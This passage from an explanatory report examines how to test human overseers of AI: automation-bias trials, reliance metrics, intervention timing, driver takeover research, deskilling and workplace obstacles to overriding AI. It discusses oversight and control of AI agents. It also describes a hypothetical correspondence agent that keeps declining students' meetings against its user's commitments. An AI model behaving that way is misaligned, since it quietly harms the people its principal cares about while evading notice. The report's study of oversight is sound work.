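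A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested people with much more relevant expertise. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases each. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

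Physicians given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on people who read the wrong advice may be larger still. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

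The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad advice after a 20-hour course. Without an untrained group, we can't tell whether the course helped. There was also no group without AI, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the benefit of correct advice, which the physicians given flawed advice didn't get in three cases. A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning physicians to training or no training, and then to correct advice, flawed advice or no AI.

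*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects, so an improvement in average accuracy doesn't rule out automation bias. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted 67 incorrect outputs from one AI but also distrusted 37 correct ones. These figures compare trust with accuracy and don't show what the physicians would have done without the AI.

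Medical schools are trying to start this training earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits and then practised with a chatbot. The spacecraft experiments suggest that the practice should include cases where the chatbot gives a wrong answer or none.

### A two-part measure of appropriate reliance

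To measure whether someone relies on an AI appropriately, the tester needs to know what they would have decided without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have the person judge each case first, then see the AI's output, and then make a final decision. This gives two scores:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

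relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person keeps their own right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Cases where the person and the AI agree from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

Suppose a radiologist reads 200 difficult scans in this way and initially disagrees with the CT tool on 62 of them. On 30 of these, the radiologist is wrong and the tool is right, and the radiologist switches in 24. On the other 32, the radiologist is right and the tool is wrong, and the radiologist holds firm in 16. Then

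RAIR = 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80 and RSR = 16 ÷ 32 = 0.50.

The radiologist accepts most good corrections but gives up half of the correct answers that the tool contradicts. Using the tool still produces eight more correct answers overall, with 24 gained and 16 lost. A hospital that compared only accuracy before and after would see an improvement and might never notice the 16 losses. It should also find out how many of the 16 were bleeds, since giving up a correct "bleed" is usually more dangerous than giving up a correct "no bleed".

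These scores are less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the RSR runs from about 0.34 to 0.66. The tester also can't decide in advance how many cases will count toward each score, because that depends on the radiologist's initial mistakes. Excellent radiologists are rarely wrong at first, so their RAIR may rest on only a few scans.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who had to identify fake hotel reviews. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw which words had influenced it. Explanations raised the average RAIR from 30% to 39%, which was borderline statistically significant. The RSR changed from 72% to 69%, which could easily be chance.

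Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in 30% of cases when it was right and in 28% when it was wrong, so they were mostly sticking to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72% as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice, but this comparison suggests they were not. With explanations, the figures were slightly better, at 39% and 31%, compared with 80% and 50% for the radiologist in the CT example. Participants' first answers were also right only about 55% of the time on a task where guessing gets 50%, so many of the right answers they kept or abandoned must have been lucky guesses, and abandoning a guess is hardly automation bias.

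Two scores are still useful because a design change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations led to a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The combined score could suggest that explanations helped people recognise errors, when there was no evidence that they did.

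Researchers haven't settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, identifies three main approaches, including this one, and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields.

### Why override and agreement rates say little

Radiologists who differ greatly as overseers can override the tool at the same rate. Hospitals may still be tempted to use this simpler measure because software can log it automatically, without anyone needing to know the correct diagnosis. In the table, radiologist C is the one from the example above, and D and E are two invented colleagues who face the same 62 disagreements.

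| Radiologist | Switches when the tool is right (of 30) | Holds firm when the tool is wrong (of 32) | Overrides (of 62) | Final answers right (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 24 | 16 | 22 | 40 |
| D | 30 | 22 | 22 | 52 |
| E | 19 | 11 | 22 | 30 |

Each of the three operators overrides the tool in 22 of the 62 disagreements, or 35%. If they leave the other 138 scans unchanged, each agrees with the tool on 89% of the 200 scans. But D never rejects a correct output, while E does about as well as someone choosing overrides at random. E would have got 32 of the 62 right by ignoring the tool.

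No fixed override rate is a good target, because a perfect overseer would override the tool exactly as often as it was wrong, and that changes with every update and every group of patients. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe the goal as following recommendations if and only if they are correct, and note that people in experiments often fail to achieve it. A very low override rate over thousands of scans with known errors is a warning sign, but a normal-looking rate doesn't show that the operator overrode the right recommendations.

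### Relying too much and choosing badly

Radiologist C has two problems. They accept the tool's answer in 40 of the 62 disagreements, although it is right in only 30, and they also accept it in some of the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the cost of these problems with four scores:

- R₀ is the better of two simple strategies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's.
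- B is the score that the person actually achieves.
- Rᵐ is the best possible score for someone who accepts the AI's answer as often as this person does, but chooses the cases ideally.
- R is the best possible score with the information available and no such restriction.

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀).

For radiologist C, R₀ is 32 and B is 40. Someone who accepted the tool's answer 40 times and chose ideally when to accept it would accept all 30 right answers and ten wrong ones, and would make 52 correct decisions, the same number as radiologist D. R is 62 if an ideal reader could get every scan right. The reliance loss is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33, and the discrimination loss is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.40. Radiologist E has the same reliance loss but a discrimination loss of 0.73.

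Telling C to trust the tool less would address only the first problem. To reduce the second, C needs to know more about when the tool fails, or to get better at reading the scans where C's judgment differs from the tool's output.

The calculation may overstate what an ideal reader could achieve, because some scans may not contain enough information for anyone to be sure. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate R in two ways, once as if every case were knowable and once after grouping similar cases together. They also object to judging reliance only by whether the AI turned out to be right. If the tool is right on 95% of scans of a certain kind and the radiologist on 70%, accepting the tool's answer is usually sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. The RSR would still count accepting that wrong answer as a failure. However, a hospital that applied this logic strictly might conclude that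 radiologists should always defer to a sufficiently accurate tool, which would leave nobody to catch its errors.

This distinction changes the interpretation of a well-known experiment. Gagan Bansal and others had people answer questions from the Law School Admission Test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no clear improvement, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did accept the AI's answers too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept.

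They also reanalysed an earlier hotel review experiment. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering the human's view, so the experiment can't show much about oversight. Telling people how accurate the AI was led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heat map of its reasons, with a similar reliance loss.

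### Overrides outside the laboratory

Field studies can show whether people's overrides improve real decisions, but they must account for missing outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied US judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. When a judge detains someone, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved if released, so the researchers developed a way to estimate each judge's performance from the outcomes they could observe.

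About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. Neither the judges' average performance nor a count of their overrides would reveal that minority. This is a reason to test overseers individually before encouraging them to override more often.

The nine-in-ten figure for judges who override badly may not apply to radiologists, because judges predict what a person will do, while radiologists look for something that is already there. But hospital records are also missing some outcomes. Bleeds that both the radiologist and the tool miss can go unrecorded, so the records will contain too few omission errors.

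### Whether judging first changes the work

Schemmer's measure requires radiologists to give an answer before they see the tool's output. In routine work, the tool may already have moved the scan up the queue and highlighted a region before the radiologist opens it. Answering first could make radiologists look more carefully than usual, or make them reluctant to change their first answer. Either way, the test would measure behavior that differs from their behavior in routine work.

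There is evidence that reliance on an AI depends on whether people make their own judgement before seeing its recommendation. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the question, and others made their own prediction first. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Judging first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to follow the AI. A hospital that tests its radiologists by having them judge first may therefore underestimate how much they over-rely on the tool in practice.

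Whether the AI or the clinician gives the first opinion may matter less for overall performance. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested different ways for 70 clinicians to work with an AI on diagnoses. According to *AI Consilium*'s summary, clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. That is reassuring about average accuracy, but it doesn't show whether they resisted wrong advice equally well in both arrangements.

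One solution is to have operators judge each scan before seeing the tool's output in their routine work too, so that the test matches the work. This adds time to every scan, and it isn't possible when the tool has to act before anyone looks at the scan, as with the reading queue.

Where the tool's output has to come first, the tester can compare groups instead. Suppose radiologists without the tool are right on 90% of a set of scans that the tool gets wrong, and similar radiologists who see its output from the start are right on 60%. The second group gives about a third fewer correct answers, which corresponds roughly to an RSR of 0.67. Each radiologist judges each scan only once, but the result describes the group rather than any one radiologist. To get an individual score, the tester could have each radiologist read the same scans with and without the tool, several weeks apart and in random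 order. Some answers would change by chance between readings, so the tester would also need to measure how many change when radiologists read scans twice without the tool.

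## Intervening in time and bringing the system to a safe state

A radiologist who correctly judges that the CT tool is wrong still has to act before the patient is harmed. The overseer can disregard an output, replace it with a correct one, reverse something the system has already done, or stop the system. The draft European standard lists the same four functions.

### Four acts that need different tests

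These acts go wrong in different ways, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Act | Example with the CT tool | How it can fail | What to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard an output | Ignore a false flag | The scan stays at the top of the queue, ahead of urgent ones | Whether the wrong output still affects anything |
| Replace an output | Report a bleed that the tool missed | The correction never reaches the treating doctor | Whether the right finding arrives, and when |
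| Reverse an action | Move scans back up the queue | Some scans stay in the wrong place | Share of the wrong actions undone |
| Stop the system | Switch the tool off after a faulty update | Colleagues take the lack of a flag as an all-clear | Time until the system is in a safe state |

Reversing is probably the hardest, because the radiologist first has to find out everything the tool did. If it wrongly moved 12 scans down the queue and the radiologist restores 11 of them, the score is 92%, but the twelfth scan may be the one with a bleed. Some actions can't be reversed. If a doctor has already sent a patient home because of a wrong "no bleed" result, correcting the report isn't enough, and somebody has to call the patient back.

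### Why a working stop button proves little

A technician can press the stop button that the AI Act calls for and confirm within a minute that the software responds. This test doesn't show whether a radiologist would realise something was wrong during a busy shift, remember the button and press it in time.

The technical check is still necessary, because an operator cannot pass the test if the control is broken. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) notes that the ISO/IEC specification on controllability emphasises observing the system, transferring control and verifying that the system is controllable. These depend mostly on the machine, so a tester should confirm that they are possible before judging the operator.

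Stopping an AI system can also cause harm. If the radiologist switches off the CT tool, the reading queue may go back to order of arrival, leaving a patient with a bleed behind 20 routine scans. A safe state for this tool would mean that it is off, everyone knows this, and somebody is sorting the scans by hand. Other systems need different safe states. Halting an AI-controlled insulin pump could leave a patient without insulin, and an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies. The tester therefore has to define the safe state in advance and measure the time until the system reaches it, which may be long after someone presses the stop button.

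Article 20(1) of the AI Act, quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), separately requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act. Such action could protect patients at every hospital that uses the tool, but would probably come too late for those in today's queue.

### Time needed and time available

An intervention works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time available.

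The time available to intervene runs from the start of the fault, whether or not anyone has noticed it, until harm can no longer be prevented. Suppose a faulty update makes the CT tool send scans with bleeds to the bottom of the queue, and the hospital has decided that no such scan may wait more than 30 minutes. The radiologist needs 12 minutes to notice the problem, five to confirm it with a colleague and two to switch off the automatic sorting. Staff then need six minutes to reorder the queue. The whole response takes 25 minutes, five less than the limit.

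Pressing the button takes only two of the 25 minutes. An exercise that begins with the instruction "stop the tool now" would leave out the 17 minutes of noticing and deciding, when most of what could go wrong would happen. The breakdown also helps the hospital decide what to improve, since a faster button could save at most two minutes, while an alarm that halved the time to notice would save six.

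To test this, the hospital could run a drill on a copy of the queue, with 20 simulated faults that start at unpredictable times. Suppose the radiologist reaches the safe state in time in 19 of them. The observed success rate is 95%, but some of that could be luck. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is the value of p that solves

20 × p¹⁹ × (1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.05.

The left side is the chance that someone whose true success rate is p gets at least 19 out of 20. The solution is about 0.78, so a radiologist who would fail more than one time in five over the long run still has about a 5% chance of doing this well. Even 20 out of 20 would give a lower bound of only 86%. The hospital should report the bound along with the observed success rate of 95%, especially if a single failure could be fatal.

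The calculation assumes the 20 faults are independent and equally difficult, which is unlikely to be true if the radiologist gets better with practice. A real fault will probably come after months without one, so the first attempt may be the best guide to how the radiologist would respond, and the hospital should report it separately. The hospital should also keep the actual times, because someone who always finishes in 29 minutes passes every trial but has almost no margin.

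### What drivers' takeover times show

The most thorough research on timely intervention concerns cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and the driver has to take over. *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (ISO/TR 21959-2, 2020), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, gives advice on designing experiments on these takeovers. It distinguishes takeovers that the system requests from those that the driver has to initiate, for example because the system has failed without a warning. An overseer's drill needs both kinds, since someone who responds quickly to an alarm may never notice a fault that doesn't trigger one.

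ISO also lists factors that experimenters should control or measure, including drowsiness, mind wandering, what drivers know about the system and whether they know which mode it is in. Short-term experience can teach drivers the system's limits and improve their takeovers, but long experience with few interruptions can make them trust it too much.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within studies help explain the spread:

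| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available rather than less | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 second |
| Alert by sound or vibration rather than by sight alone | −1.41 seconds (few studies) |

Drivers were slower when they had more time, which Zhang and colleagues explain by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver who isn't in a hurry may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. Similarly, a radiologist who takes 20 minutes in a drill without a deadline might manage in ten if necessary, so the drill should have the same deadline as the real hazard. People also get faster with practice, which is a reason to report the first attempt separately, because an average over repeated trials would make them look faster than they are when a fault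 surprises them.

The average is also the wrong number for judging safety, because collisions depend on the slowest responses and reported averages leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. Nearly all the studies also used simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Takeover times measured in simulators don't apply to roads, let alone to radiology, but the lessons about designing a test probably do.

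Liang and colleagues divide the time a system should allow into the expected takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies from which they could calculate both, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended buffer was 6.00 seconds, so the time allowed was more than three times what the average driver needed to start responding. But drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, so a longer warning isn't always better. A hospital could have the same problem if the CT tool raised alerts hours before anyone had to act.

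### Fast interventions can be bad ones

A test of takeover also has to measure what the person does after taking control, because the most dangerous conditions could score best on speed alone. ISO counts both the response time and how well the driver controls the vehicle immediately afterwards. In a 2016 experiment by Zeeb and others, which ISO describes, reading or watching a video didn't delay drivers in grasping the wheel but made their steering significantly worse. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which short deadlines or mental workload led to fast but hazardous braking and steering.

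Quality is harder to score. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of takeover quality and found no generally accepted criterion. One common indicator is the minimum time to collision, or how close the car came to hitting something. A driver can improve it by braking abruptly, which may be uncomfortable for the occupants and dangerous for the car behind. Testers need to decide which results matter before they see the data, or they could pick the indicator that makes the operator look competent.

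For the faulty queue, a good intervention might mean that the urgent scans are back at the front, no other scan is lost and colleagues know that the sorting is off. A radiologist who takes 11 minutes but finds all three bleeds at the bottom of the queue is a better overseer than one who turns off the sorting in four minutes and returns to reading, leaving the bleeds there.

The simplest solution is to report how many interventions were in time and how many were both in time and correct. If only 16 of the 19 timely interventions in the drill left the queue in the right order, the combined success rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, with a lower bound of about 60%. Reporting both counts shows whether the radiologist needs to act faster or more carefully.

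### The skill that intervention depends on

Replacing the CT tool's output requires a radiologist who can read the scan, and switching the tool off requires staff who can sort the queue without it. Automation may erode these skills, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle the situations the designers couldn't automate. These situations tend to be difficult, so the operator needs more skill than before but gets less practice. The operator also has to monitor a system that rarely fails, which people do badly.

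Bainbridge observed that the first generation of operators may do well because they learned the job by hand. Their successors won't have had that experience. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. If experienced radiologists pass a hospital's test in the CT tool's first year, the hospital learns little about how trainees who have always worked with the tool would do.

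A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and others offers some evidence of the problem in medicine. Four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors find growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), the study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

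That would mean about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations, but the study can't show that AI caused the drop. It was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for measured differences such as age and sex, but other differences may have remained. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how many growths they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Each doctor did too few examinations to analyse separately.

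Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study with Budzyń, speculated to Rogelberg (2025) that over-reliance was part of the reason. The researchers concluded, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, that the result suggests "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". Doctors who are used to AI may search less actively, and could perhaps recover quickly if someone pointed this out. There is also evidence against deskilling from a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and others. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls its findings a "reassuring signal".

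A hospital can test directly for skill loss by having its radiologists read a set of scans before it introduces the CT tool, then read equivalent sets without the tool at regular intervals afterwards. The first reading is essential because, without it, a low score later could mean that the radiologist was never good at reading that kind of scan. The hospital should also have staff sort the queue by hand from time to time, to test that skill and preserve it.

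### Agents that act too fast for review

AI agents carry out many steps without asking for approval, and some of these, such as sending an email or paying a refund, have effects outside the system. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a careful review of each takes 30 seconds, one reviewer would need five hours to check an hour of its work. More reviewers could keep up, but the agent would then have to wait for a person at every step, which defeats the purpose of using an agent.

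Overseers don't have to approve every action, as Baum and Laux point out, but they need enough time to intervene when it matters. How much time they have depends largely on whether the action can be undone. An overseer may have days to correct a mislabeled file, but can stop a confidential document from reaching a journalist only before the agent sends it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of autonomy, from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that carry out many steps alone. To give overseers time to decide, a provider could choose a point in between, where the agent holds only irreversible actions for human approval and continues with work that doesn't depend on them.

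Data from the AI company Anthropic show how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A summary by jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for users with 750 or more sessions, and reports that interruptions rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to move from checking every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. The typical turn, the stretch of work between a user's messages, lasted about 45 seconds, which left little time to interrupt.

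Nobody recorded which interruptions were justified or how many harmful actions went through, so we can't conclude that experienced users are better overseers. Users who approve each action can refuse one without interrupting, so some of the rise in interruptions may come from the switch to automatic approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval is the default setting, so part of that switch may just be users adjusting the product to their preferences.

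The risk management part of the draft European standard includes the clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, along with the clauses on risk scenarios and reaction timeframes. This makes sense because a provider has to work out how quickly harm would follow before it can know whether a person could intervene in time. Nannini and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had still published no guidance specific to agents by early 2026.

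Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose moving much of the overseer's work to before the agent acts. The overseer writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should respect, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. Technical safeguards help enforce these rules while the agent works. Afterwards, the overseer inspects what the agent did and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues present this anticipatory oversight as an addition to real-time intervention, since the rules determine when the agent has to call for help.

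Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. But over a week, most of the meetings it declines are with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to mentoring and would object to this pattern, but wouldn't find it by checking any one refusal. A rule that protects time for students could prevent the problem if the leader thought of it in advance.

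That condition is the proposal's main weakness. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can specify everything beforehand, so they want the overseer to keep revising the rules. But a revision comes after the first harm, and it doesn't help the person affected if that harm is irreversible. They also discuss the risk of an illusion of control, in which people feel in charge because they wrote the rules. Their argument is philosophical, so experiments are still needed to test whether overseers can write good enough rules.

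A tester could investigate this by having overseers write rules for an agent in a simulated environment and planting harmful actions among its tasks. One score would be the share of harmful actions that the rules block or refer to a person, and another would be the share of harmless actions that they hold up. If the rules refer actions to the overseer but don't block any outright, then

share of harmful actions stopped = share referred × share recognised × share stopped in time.

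If the rules refer 90% of harmful actions to the overseer, and the overseer recognises 70% of those and stops 95% of the recognised ones in time, only about 60% of all harmful actions are stopped. Making the agent wait for the overseer's answer would remove the time limit but raise that share only to 63%. In this example, helping the overseer recognise harmful actions would do far more good than giving them a faster way to stop the agent.

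The formula doesn't cover harm like the declined student meetings, where no single action is wrong. A tester could plant such patterns in the logs for some weeks, as in the test for a safety officer who watches for drift. If an overseer takes a month to find the pattern, it is too late to help the students who needed help that month.

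## Authority, motivation and working conditions

An overseer who does well on every test of ability may still let a wrong output through at work. The employer may not allow objections, the job may leave no time for them, or the overseer may have learned that objecting brings trouble. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions cover these obstacles, but tests of ability mostly leave them out. In a laboratory, people have a working reject button, plenty of time and no manager, and they know the researchers want them to find errors.

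| Reason for not acting | Mainly a matter of | Usual laboratory conditions | Check at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | Employer | Everyone can reject outputs | Permissions and escalation records |
| Too little time | Job | Generous time limit or none | Time allotted against time needed |
| Penalty for objecting or slowing work | Employer | No consequences | Treatment of people who override |
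| Shared responsibility | Job | One person works alone | Seeded errors for pairs as well as individuals |
| No wish to object | Person, though the employer influences it | Finding errors is the whole task | Unannounced drills under normal workload |

### Authority on paper and in practice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 flawed assumptions about oversight. Two concern the technology, including the assumption that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and systems interact, including the assumptions that operators have the authority to decide and a practical way to override the system. The other three are that operators know what to do, can do it and have intentions that suit the role. The EDPS illustrates the list with real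 cases and earlier research, so the paper shows how oversight can fail but not how often.

Between 2014 and 2019, a Polish system sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much help they got. Advisers were officially allowed to change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Inspecting the software alone would not have revealed these problems, because the override function worked.

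A tester should log in with an ordinary overseer's account and try to reject an output, then look at what happened to real objections. Escalation records should show who received each objection, how long they took to answer and whether anything changed. The tester can also compare override rates across offices. If similar offices override 3% of outputs, an office that handled 500 cases would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of recording no overrides by luck. A count of zero would therefore be a good reason to ask that office's staff, in confidence, what their manager has told them, although the comparison wouldn't show that the other offices override the right cases.

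### One minute per case

The time an overseer needs depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. A tester can measure this time by letting trained overseers work without a deadline until they reach the required score, then compare it with the time the job allows.

Suppose a welfare office gives an official 60 automated benefit decisions an hour to check, which allows one minute per case. In a test that allowed three minutes per case, the official caught 90% of the wrong decisions. If the official still spends three minutes on each case, they can check only 20 of the 60 and will catch about 30% of the errors, assuming the errors are spread evenly. If the official skims all 60 instead, they may catch a different share of the errors, and the office would have to repeat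 the test with a one-minute limit to find out. To check every case at the tested standard, the office would need three officials.

Even one minute is optimistic, because objections take time too:

time per case = (minutes available − number of objections × minutes per objection) ÷ number of cases.

If the official objects to six of 60 decisions an hour and each objection takes five minutes to write up, 30 minutes remain for checking, or 30 seconds per case. Halving the objections would raise this to 45 seconds. An official who is behind schedule can therefore catch up by objecting less, even if nobody has told them to.

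### Two people checking the same case

Employers sometimes add a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses. If each catches 70% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. But each may be less careful because the other is also checking. If that lowers their individual rates to 45%, the pair catches 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, the same as one careful reviewer working alone.

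The EDPS describes two ways to organise checks by two people. The second person can review the first person's decision, or each can judge the case without knowing what the other decided. Judging separately prevents the first judgement from influencing the second, but each person may still rely on the other to catch errors. A tester can check for this by seeding errors and comparing the pair's catch rate with the rate each person achieves alone.

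### When objecting is costly

Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS classifies this as a failure of the operators' intentions, but management set the targets, so replacing the staff would probably have changed little.

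The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, some from an AI without that design, and some saw none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They may not have recognised the unfairness, but they also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, and training in error detection wouldn't change that.

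Radiologists who disagree with an AI may face more legal risk. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a study in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The article also reports that in earlier work by the same team, jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed. Michael Bernstein, who led an earlier study with more than 1,300 participants, told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something the AI found could be legally worse than missing it without AI.

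These were hypothetical cases, and real juries hear far more evidence. But a radiologist who knows of the results has a reason to accept a flag they believe is false. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes the team on biases "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI". Reading each scan twice would offer some protection but take more time. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong may also help. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when both the AI and the radiologist had missed a bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

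An employer can check its incentives by comparing how it treats staff who wrongly override an output with how it treats staff who accept a wrong one. If managers question every mistaken override but nobody who accepted a wrong output, accepting is safer for staff. Sterz and colleagues note that paperwork can also discourage overrides, because people who have to file a report afterwards may leave a wrong output alone if they think they can't explain their objection well. The tester should also check whether people who frequently override outputs get worse appraisals or lose shifts, after allowing for how many of their overrides were right.

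The law protects some overseers from such treatment. The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers digital labour platforms, such as food delivery apps. It requires them to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions about workers and protects those people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing the job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive doesn't cover a hospital's CT tool, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires that overseers have authority and support but doesn't mention this kind of protection.

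### Oversight as a job

Some overseers have authority and no reason to fear objecting, but still don't do the work as intended. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 12 people who had grading experience in computer science or psychology. The participants worked in four groups of three over two two-hour sessions. In the first session, they had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each, and then discussed the experience. In the second, they designed a better interface on paper.

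Checking all 82 answers would have left about 15 seconds for each, but most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient. They knew how to grade, but weren't sure what overseeing a grader involved or who was responsible for mistakes. Some felt useless, bored or tired, others were stressed, and some were willing to finish the work in their free time.

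One participant focused on answers with full marks because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another found it more satisfying to look for students the AI had graded too harshly. If overseers follow such preferences, overly generous grades may go unchecked. Testers should therefore report the catch rates for harsh and generous errors separately, since an average could hide an unwillingness to correct one kind.

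Faas and colleagues interpret the results using SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. They derive 12 points for designers to consider. For example, an interface can group borderline cases so that the overseer's work matters more, or leave out the "accept" button on individual answers so that people don't go back to grading each one.

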